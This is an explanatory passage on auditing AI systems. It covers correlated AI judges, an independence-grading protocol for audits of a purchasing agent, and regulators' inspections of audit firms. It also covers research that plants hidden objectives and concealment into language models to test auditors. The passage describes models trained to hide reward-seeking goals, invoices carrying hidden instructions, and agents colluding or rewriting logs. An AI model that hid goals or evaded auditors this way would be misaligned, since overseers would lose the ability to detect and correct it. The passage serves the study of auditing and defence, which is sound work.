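*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges.

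Agreement among the models was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent.

Ambiguity in the questions seems to explain part of this result, since Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of questions. When a question is ambiguous, a model can disagree with the majority without making a clear mistake. But on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. In a separate test where models chose the better of two answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

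*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for another panel, in which ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Neither study tested audits, so agents that check invoices could be more or less correlated than these judges.

The formula is also limited for audits because it describes how much the panel's average verdict varies, which doesn't determine how often every reviewer misses the same fault. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults and the correlation is 0.44. If some faults fool every reviewer and the rest are missed independently, about 4.6 percent of faults will get past all nine reviewers on a panel, and adding more reviewers will hardly help. If faults instead range gradually from easy to hard, that figure could be only 0.9 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit this point to a reader named Toeda, say that only tests with three or more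 reviewers can distinguish the two cases.

### Three grades instead of one label

Auditors usually describe themselves as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead give each audit three grades from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the auditee share | What tampering the evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model and version, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | None, because the evidence is the agent's own account |
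| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Changes by the agent, because the provider keeps the log |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Later changes by the operator or provider, because the records are signed and an outside witness holds the log's root |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Invention of records before they enter the log, because protected hardware produces them |

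The self-report scores 0 in all three columns. The internal audit scores 1, 0 and 1, and the external audit scores 2, 3 and 3. New York's hiring law sets requirements only for the first column, since its definition of an independent auditor doesn't mention shared technology or altered records.

Some of the grades are debatable. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the EU's notified bodies a 3 for control, but the provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, so 2 seems a better fit. They also give the internal audit a 0 for shared components, but say only that the two agents have the same model family and data connections. If the auditing agent ran on a different version of the model, the grade would be 1 under the table.

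The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even if a regulator appointed an auditor with full legal powers, the audit would get a 0 if the auditor ran the purchasing agent's own model on the agent's own account of its work. The argument for this rule is that someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. For example, false records can produce a clean report even if the auditor is honest and uses a different model.

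The rule assumes that a 2 in one column is as strong as a 2 in another, but nobody has calibrated the columns against each other. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an internal team with different technology and well-protected records (1, 3, 3) catches more of the hardest faults than an audit graded 2, 2, 2, although its overall grade is lower. Averaging the grades would be worse, because when they tried all 64 combinations, the average gave an audit too much credit in 92 percent of them, compared with 27 percent for the lowest grade. They want auditors to publish all three grades, which seems right, since a company that compared only the overall grades would choose the worse audit here.

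### The seven steps

The protocol tells an auditor how to arrive at the grades:

1. List the purchasing agent's tools, permissions, memory and connected systems, and do the same for any auditing agent.
2. Establish who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party. This determines the control grade.
3. Identify the models, tools, safeguards and hosting that both agents actually used. This determines the grade for shared components.
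4. Collect the evidence, grade every record that the opinion will depend on, and note what each one covers. The lowest of these grades is the evidence grade.
5. Test the purchasing agent with attacks, such as invoices that contain hidden instructions, from a system that doesn't share all its components.
6. Have a named person decide on the opinion. That person must have the authority to withhold it.
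7. Publish the opinion, the three grades and the share of important records whose coverage is known. If anyone has measured the auditor's detection and false-flag rates, publish both.

An outsider can check much of this, for example by comparing step 2 with contracts and payment records. Step 3 is harder to check because it depends on vendors telling the truth. If a vendor won't disclose which model its product uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. Vendors may object to this cap, but without it they could improve their grade by keeping quiet.

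Step 4 keeps coverage separate from the grades because even a record that gets a 3 for evidence can be incomplete, like the lender's log, which recorded nothing before the scoring stage. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a real case from a company that records the contents of public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because its software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit.

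The protocol therefore requires each important record to state whether the reading finished, which set of items it came from, and what someone left out and why. If a record lacks this statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the software read. An auditor would still need an outside count, such as the number of payments the bank made, to check that the statement is true.

### Where the 5.9 percent comes from

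Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the internal audit catches only 5.9 percent of the faults that the purchasing agent has already missed and that the audit could in principle detect. These detectable faults are of only two kinds, the hidden instruction and the duplicate invoice.

If there are 1,000 faults and the purchasing agent misses 10 percent of them, it misses 100. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90 of these misses have a cause that the auditing agent shares, so it misses those faults too. It catches nearly all of the other ten. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60 percent of what it finds, perhaps because it answers to the same managers. The team therefore reports 5.9 of the 100 faults that the purchasing agent missed.

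They chose all three numbers themselves, and none comes from watching an audit. The same method gives these results for six arrangements:

| Arrangement | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, tamper-evident log | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
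| Internal team, different technology, protected hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology, protected hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On these figures, a company gets much more for its money by giving its own audit team different technology and better records than by paying an outside firm to run the same model.

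The label "internal audit" makes the 5.9 percent sound worse than it is, because the model includes only the second agent's contribution and not the human team's own checks. An experienced accountant reviewing the payments might notice the duplicate invoice without help from either agent.

### Which results hold up

The 5.9 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the share of misses with a common cause from 80 to 95 percent, and the chance that the team reports a fault from 40 to 80 percent. The result ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 percent.

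Even this range assumes that the two agents nearly always miss the same faults. Kohli's measurements suggest that related models may be less alike. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families 0.39. If each agent misses 10 percent of faults, the joint-miss formula implies that an auditor from the same family would catch about 51 percent of what the purchasing agent missed, and one from another family about 55 percent. With the same 60 percent chance of reporting, the internal audit would report roughly 30 percent of the faults the purchasing agent missed, instead of 5.9 percent.

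That comparison isn't quite fair, because Kohli's related models were different products, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two copies of one model would probably share more mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found a larger benefit from variety. Two of its judges that differed only in the random starting point of training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing vendors therefore probably helps, but nobody knows whether it helps as much in an audit as Ghanem and Al-Bander assume.

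The zeros for the rewritten log and secret cooperation follow from the assumption that an auditor can't discover either fault from logs that the operator or provider could have changed, so they don't depend on any of these numbers. That assumption is reasonable for an auditor who has only the logs, but a good auditor would also compare them with bank records or write to suppliers.

The external audit also outperformed the internal one under the least favourable assumptions that Ghanem and Al-Bander tried for the external audit's technology. Of the faults each was worst at finding, the external audit still found 45.8 percent and the internal audit found none.

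The model doesn't count false alarms, so an auditor that flagged every invoice would score perfectly. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this, and it is why step 7 calls for both rates. They propose to test the model by putting the four faults into real agents and measuring what different auditors catch.

### What regulators have found at audit firms

Accounting firms have used software to check whole sets of transactions for years. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) reports that some auditors using this software hadn't properly evaluated whether the data the company gave them was reliable, and some hadn't properly evaluated the items that the software flagged.

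Inspections in 2020 found that some auditors who used data analysis tools on revenue hadn't ensured that the information was accurate, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Big Data Analysis Goes Under U.S. Audit Inspection Scrutiny* (2021).

A tool that examines every transaction can flag hundreds of them, which makes following up difficult. Under the PCAOB's new rules, an auditor who investigates a flagged item must consider whether it reveals an error in the accounts, a weak control or a risk the auditor had overlooked. The rules apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies will first apply them to their 2026 accounts. They address data analysis in general, not AI specifically.

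These findings predate most use of generative AI in audits. When PCAOB staff interviewed firms for *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), the firms were using it mainly for administration and research, and some banned it from audit procedures.

The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), asked whether firms know if their tools improve audits. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) covered the six largest UK firms, including Deloitte, EY and KPMG, which also conducted most of the first DSA audits. All six tested their tools before using them, but none formally measured the effect on audit quality. One firm had targets for how often staff used its tools. The firms described their practices in 2024 and may have improved since.

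KPMG UK's head of audit quality said that assessing AI's impact on quality is "a subjective matter", according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). She said the firm carefully monitored adoption and was close to having AI available to every auditor on every engagement. A firm could at least test a tool on old accounts whose errors it already knows and count how many the tool finds, though she is right that nobody can reduce the quality of a whole audit to one number.

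In March 2026, the FRC published *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which it described in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance warns that a model can leave out important information because it can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and that small errors can grow as one part of a system passes its output to the next. Auditors can also misuse correct output. For example, if a tool finds the leases in a set of contracts and summarises those passages, an auditor might mistake this for a summary of the whole contracts.

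The FRC hasn't yet shown how often such errors affect real audits. It planned to review the use of generative AI at eight large UK firms later in 2026, according to DataSnipper, which sells software to auditors.

### When an AI auditor is worth using

The best argument for AI auditors is that they can read every record, including those with rare faults that a sample would probably miss. An auditing agent could read a year of a large company's invoices within days, at a much lower cost than a team of people.

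But much of this work doesn't require AI. Ordinary software can compare quantities and prices, or search for two invoices with the same number, and it can't follow a hidden instruction in a supplier's note. This is why the external audit in Ghanem and Al-Bander's example includes rule-based software. Such software still depends on correct data and the right rules. A language model is more useful for material that rules handle badly, such as contracts, emails and the purchasing agent's written reasoning. For these, a model from a different vendor is probably the better choice even if the benefit is small, because switching usually costs little compared with the audit.

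Using a second agent is also better than using none, even if the two make many of the same mistakes. But managers may treat agreement between the two agents as proof and stop checking. The PCAOB's findings suggest this is a realistic worry, since trained auditors failed to evaluate some of the items that much simpler software had flagged.

People can check for shared mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the invoices that both agents approved, but finding no errors in the sample doesn't rule out rare errors. The reviewer must work from the original documents, because a summary by either agent could repeat the mistake.

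## Testing auditors on models with planted faults

An accountant who finds 24 bad invoices among 10,000 can't say what share of the bad invoices she caught, because nobody knows how many there were. The same problem affects nearly every audit, because nobody would need the audit if a complete list of the system's faults already existed. In rare cases, later events supply part of the answer, as when Tesla admitted that it had the missing snapshot.

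Planting known faults makes it possible to measure what share of them an auditor finds. Suppose a colleague adds 50 bad invoices to a copy of a company's records before an accountant checks them, and she finds 40 of those along with 24 real bad invoices. Her detection rate for planted invoices is 80 percent. If she is equally good at finding real ones, the records contained about 30 and she missed about six. If she is only half as likely to find a real one, they contained about 60 and she missed about 36. The method therefore depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones.

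Planting a fault in a language model takes more work, because researchers have to train the model to behave badly in some particular way.

### Anthropic's exercise of March 2025

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They ran what they call an auditing game, in which one group deliberately trains a fault into a model and other groups try to identify it.

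During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. Marks and colleagues trained their model to pursue high scores for their own sake, even when this made its answers worse for users, and to hide this goal. One symptom was that the model recommended bottled water too often.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams uncovered the planted objective. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the team that failed could only query the model.

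One team's failure can't establish that auditors need deep access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. Better evidence came a few months later, when Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for examining the model's internals and a search engine for its training data were key to winning.

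### How much three successes in four can prove

Four trials also say little about the detection rate. The exact method for calculating a 95 percent interval, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, asks which true rates are compatible with the result. The lower limit is the rate *p* at which three or more successes in four would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.19

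The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − *p*⁴ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.99

The true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. The Wilson interval, which suited the sample of 100 messages in the OpenAI investigation, would give 30 to 95 percent here. The exact method, which gives the wider range, seems sensible with so few trials because it is more cautious.

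| Faults found | Observed rate | Exact 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |

Even the accountant's 50 planted invoices leave a lot of uncertainty. Estimating a rate of 75 percent to within five percentage points would take about 290 independent trials. Human teams can't provide that many, because expert auditors are scarce and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the same test.

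### Automated auditors

AI agents can play as often as researchers like, since each run starts without any memory of the last one. In July 2025, Anthropic tested three:

- An investigator agent played the March 2025 game and found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.
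- An evaluation agent received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. In 88 percent of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

As described, only the evaluation agent's task included a comparison with models that lacked the planted behaviour, and the agent was told what to look for. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for seven in ten is 35 to 93 percent. Anthropic also warns that it had used the March 2025 game to improve the investigator as well as to test it, so the 42 percent figure may be too high.

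Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of test models. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it. The researchers also trained each copy not to reveal the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining these choices gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

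Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post that, before concealment training, models trained on documents revealed their planted behaviour in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, and models trained on conversations did so in response to about 9 percent. The stronger concealment method reduced these figures to about 2 and 1 percent.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each test model and then made up to ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs on every model for each set. These are some of the results:

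| Tools | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

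Some tools made the agent perform worse. With the honesty adjustment, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. With Petri's transcripts, the agent asked the model far fewer questions of its own. The agent found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but in only 37 with the transcripts.

Tools that examined the models' internals never did as well overall as the best tools that worked from outside. AuditBench and the March 2025 experiment gave auditors different access, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The successful human teams in the March experiment had the training data, which the agent in AuditBench didn't. The agent's best outside tools also required control over the exact text the model received, which ordinary customers of a commercial model may not have.

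How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Across all the tool sets, the agent found an average of 51.3 percent of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent in the hardest. A company selling an auditing agent could truthfully advertise either figure. More capable models have come out since Haiku 4.5, so current agents would probably do better on both groups.

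Each figure in the table comes from 896 runs, but these covered only 14 behaviours, and runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation were 0.5, then by the formula for panels of AI auditors, the 64 runs on each behaviour would be equivalent to about two independent runs, and all 896 to about 28. The margin of error for the 35.5 percent would then be about 18 percentage points for a new set of behaviours, compared with about three if all the runs were independent. Comparisons between tools are more reliable, because every tool was tested on the same models.

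### Errors in the answer key

AuditBench's success rate doesn't measure false flags. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeded even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A real audit report with nine false allegations out of ten could seriously harm the auditee, and readers would soon stop believing the auditor. To measure false flags, researchers would have to include models without planted faults. If an auditor raised no false flags on 30 of these, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on her false-flag rate at about 10 percent.

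Even a model without planted faults can have other faults. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the oddities Llama had before they trained it. If an agent reported one of these, its finding would be real but wrong according to the answer key.

A planted fault can also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller base model than the Llama that Sheshadri and colleagues also used. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The other six may still show the behaviour sometimes, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed their planted behaviours more than ordinary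 Llama did. But if six of the 13 had no fault, a perfect auditor would score only 54 percent.

### What access, data and computing power each contribute

Goyal and colleagues, including Sarah Cen, used cases with known answers to measure what auditors gain from different resources. Cen also co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which argued that an informative audit requires at least black-box access.

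Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers and then has to judge new ones. They gave it three tasks and varied three resources:

| | Measuring unfairness | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small simulated classifiers | 1,500 small simulated classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
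| Access | Decision, then raw score, then three internal layers | Decision, then raw score, then three internal layers | Reply, then word probabilities, then internal layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Computing power (the probe's adjustable numbers) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

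A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Goyal and colleagues first gave the probes access to the layer nearest the output, then to layers further from it. They ran every combination of resources 64 times because chance affects how well a probe learns.

The probe had to estimate a classifier's unfairness, measured as the difference between its average predictions for two groups. For example, if the true gap were 12 percentage points and the probe estimated 9, its error would be 3 points. A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

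This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so examining the internals can't add much. The number of queries matters because small samples are noisy. A simple comparison of approval rates has a standard error of up to 50 percentage points with two yes-or-no decisions from each group, and up to 10 with 50 from each group. If the data is complete, the result supports the basic method of New York's hiring audits, which compare outcomes without examining the software.

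**Manipulated answers.** Suppose an auditor asks how a lender's software would treat an applicant the software would refuse. The lender secretly submits a similar applicant whom the software would approve, and passes on that answer. The approval is a real output of the lender's model, so it doesn't look suspicious.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the decision stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it contains details about the applicant that later layers discard.

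Access was therefore decisive, but these gains raised the average only to about 0.69, a figure that includes probes with very little data. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

The simulated cheating lender also handed over the internals for the substitute applicant. A more determined lender might alter them to match the real applicant. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers would be harder than faking a decision, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it.

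With a decision log, an auditor can also check for this kind of cheating by having the lender re-run some of last year's decisions. If a scoring model always gives the same output for the same input, a mismatch means something is wrong with the log, the model or the answer. A lender could still replay the logged answers for old applications and cheat only on new ones. The auditor could prevent this by running the model herself, if she could confirm by its hash that her copy was the one in use.

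**Lies.** For the third task, the probe had to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer under those instructions to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The average AUROC was:

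| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no internals. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. Full access helped far more with Mistral's model than with Google's Gemma, because probes given only the reply already scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model.

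The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something dangerous. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data made these results slightly worse on average, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned to detect instructions to lie rather than lying itself.

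Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could trade one resource for another, such as more queries in return for less access. Their results support this trade for measuring unfairness but not for detecting manipulation, because no amount of data helped a probe that had access only to decisions.

It is unclear how well the results apply to real audits. The simulated classifiers have five input features and fewer than 900 parameters each, and only the third task involved real language models. To measure unfairness, the probe learned from 1,155 classifiers with known true gaps, which no ordinary auditor has. Many of the charts also show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test itself, but a real auditor wouldn't know which of her attempts was best.

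### Are planted faults easier to find than real ones?

Planted faults are probably easier to find in some ways than faults that arise during ordinary training. Teaching a model one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internals, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that those changes are unusually easy to read. Faults from ordinary training may be more spread out. An auditor in an experiment also knows there is a fault to find, so she keeps looking, while an auditor who has read 5,000 sound loan files may have stopped expecting a bad one.

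Planted faults may be harder to find than real ones in other ways. The researchers in these experiments trained their models to conceal the fault, whereas hiring software with a badly chosen cut-off has had no such training. Real faults also harm people, whose complaints and lawsuits can give auditors leads. The auditors in these experiments had no such leads, because nobody had complained about the planted behaviours.

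We don't know which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between kinds of fault. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 for unfamiliar lies suggests that a detection rate measured on one kind of fault may not hold for another. AuditBench's models also varied greatly in how hard they were to audit, although they had the same 14 behaviours.

*Auditing the Audit* (2026), a case study of tests on two small language models, objects that deliberate fault injection "presupposes you already know which faults to inject". The study instead recorded the mistakes its own testing software made, several of which would have changed the main findings if nobody had noticed them. Such a record can include faults that nobody anticipated, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate because it lists only the mistakes that someone caught.

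Planted faults are useful for exposing an audit method's blind spots. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied a method for detecting whether a model has trained on the questions in a public test. The auditor rewords the questions and checks whether the model's score falls. When the researchers planted this kind of cheating, the method missed a substantial share of its effect, so they warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model hasn't trained on the test.

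The experiments above concern models, but the same method would work for decision logs. An authority could add defective entries to a copy of a lender's log, such as refusals based on the wrong cut-off, and give it to several audit firms. It should use many kinds of defect, from obvious to subtle, and publish the detection rate for each kind. It would also have to replace the defects regularly, or the firms would learn to look only for those.

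### Repeating audits and comparing auditors

A second auditor can examine the same system without knowing its faults in advance. This can expose a weak first audit, as when the state comptroller re-examined New York employers and found far more possible violations than the city had. But a second audit that uses the same data and software will repeat any errors in them. Auditors can also reach different results because they covered different duties, as X's two auditors did under the DSA.

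High agreement can mean very little when faults are rare. If two auditors each flag 20 of 1,000 loan files completely at random, they will agree on about 96 percent of the files, because both leave most of them unflagged. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two auditors flag ten files in common and each flags ten that the other does not, they agree on 980 files, or 98 percent. But kappa is only (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49.

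The overlap between two auditors' findings can also give a rough detection rate. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one auditor finds 20 real faults, another finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so her detection rate is about 50 percent. If her 15 faults are about half of the total, there are about 30 in all. Together they found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the auditors' misses are independent. If both find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, the true total is higher, perhaps much higher.

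### What accreditation checks

An accreditation body assesses whether organisations are competent to issue certificates. For AI, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. These include requirements on the auditors' knowledge of AI, their impartiality and the time they spend on an audit.

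Accreditation can keep out firms with unqualified staff or obvious conflicts of interest, but a firm that passes can still miss half the faults in the systems it examines. An accreditation body could catch some of these firms by making applicants audit a test system with planted faults. Laboratories already take a similar test, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows.

### What official inspectors find

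Financial auditing has the most developed system of official inspection. In 2025, staff of the PCAOB, the US regulator of audit firms, examined parts of 780 audits of public companies by 143 firms. According to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, the share with serious deficiencies fell sharply for most kinds of firm:

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
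| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

Audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB inspects separately, did much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

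A deficiency of the kind in the table means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support her opinion when she signed it, not that the opinion was wrong. If she approves a shop's accounts without counting the stock, her audit is deficient even if all the stock is there. She can also count carefully and still miss a well-hidden fraud. The share of Big Four audits that reached a wrong conclusion could therefore be higher or lower than 8 percent.

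It isn't the deficiency rate for all Big Four audits either. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, and inspectors examine only parts of each one. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, is right to say in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings aren't meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

Small samples also make it hard to rank the firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports rates of 5 percent for Deloitte and EY, 9 percent for PwC and 13 percent for KPMG. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm, so PwC's rate represents six audits. If those 64 had been a random sample, the exact interval for PwC's rate would run from 3.5 to 19 percent. The gap between EY and KPMG is only five audits and could easily be due to chance.

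*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance for the Big Four as a whole at one in 14,000. It calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent, and raises the possibility that inspectors have become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post calls this explanation speculative, since the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. The firms may also have improved, as they had the year before.

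The Big Four's rate had earlier risen from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Each figure depends on both the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspectors. The PCAOB could separate the two by giving its current inspectors some audit files from 2022 without telling them what their predecessors had found. If they reported far fewer deficiencies, at least part of the improvement since 2022 would be due to less strict inspection.

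## Annual audits of frontier developers in the United States

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly decided for themselves whether to be audited. OpenAI, for example, set the terms of the outside investigation in August 2026. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require an independent audit of the largest frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Those developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. California passed two laws in September on who may audit AI, but neither requires a company to be audited.

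California and New York already required frontier developers to publish safety information. Advocates wanted both states to require audits too, but both dropped the provision from their final laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The Act requires audits of developers of such models if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that sells a small model for screening job applicants needs no audit under this law, even if the model screens applicants unfairly.

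The law is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
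- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for managing these risks. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including which abilities it considers dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from using models internally. The law doesn't set a minimum strictness for these rules, so a company with modest promises could pass its audit while a more ambitious competitor fails. Brundage and colleagues note that existing frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards, which gives an auditor little to verify.

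The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and met the related duties, such as publishing a report with each new model and sending the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. In a report, the auditor must state whether the company "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

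This is mainly an audit of documents and controls, and the law never explicitly requires the auditor to test a model. However, the audit could involve the models in two ways. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model for its ability to help make weapons, the auditor could repeat some of the tests. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor may have to examine a model to check whether a statement about it is true. But the ban doesn't apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor might only check that the developer had grounds for what it said.

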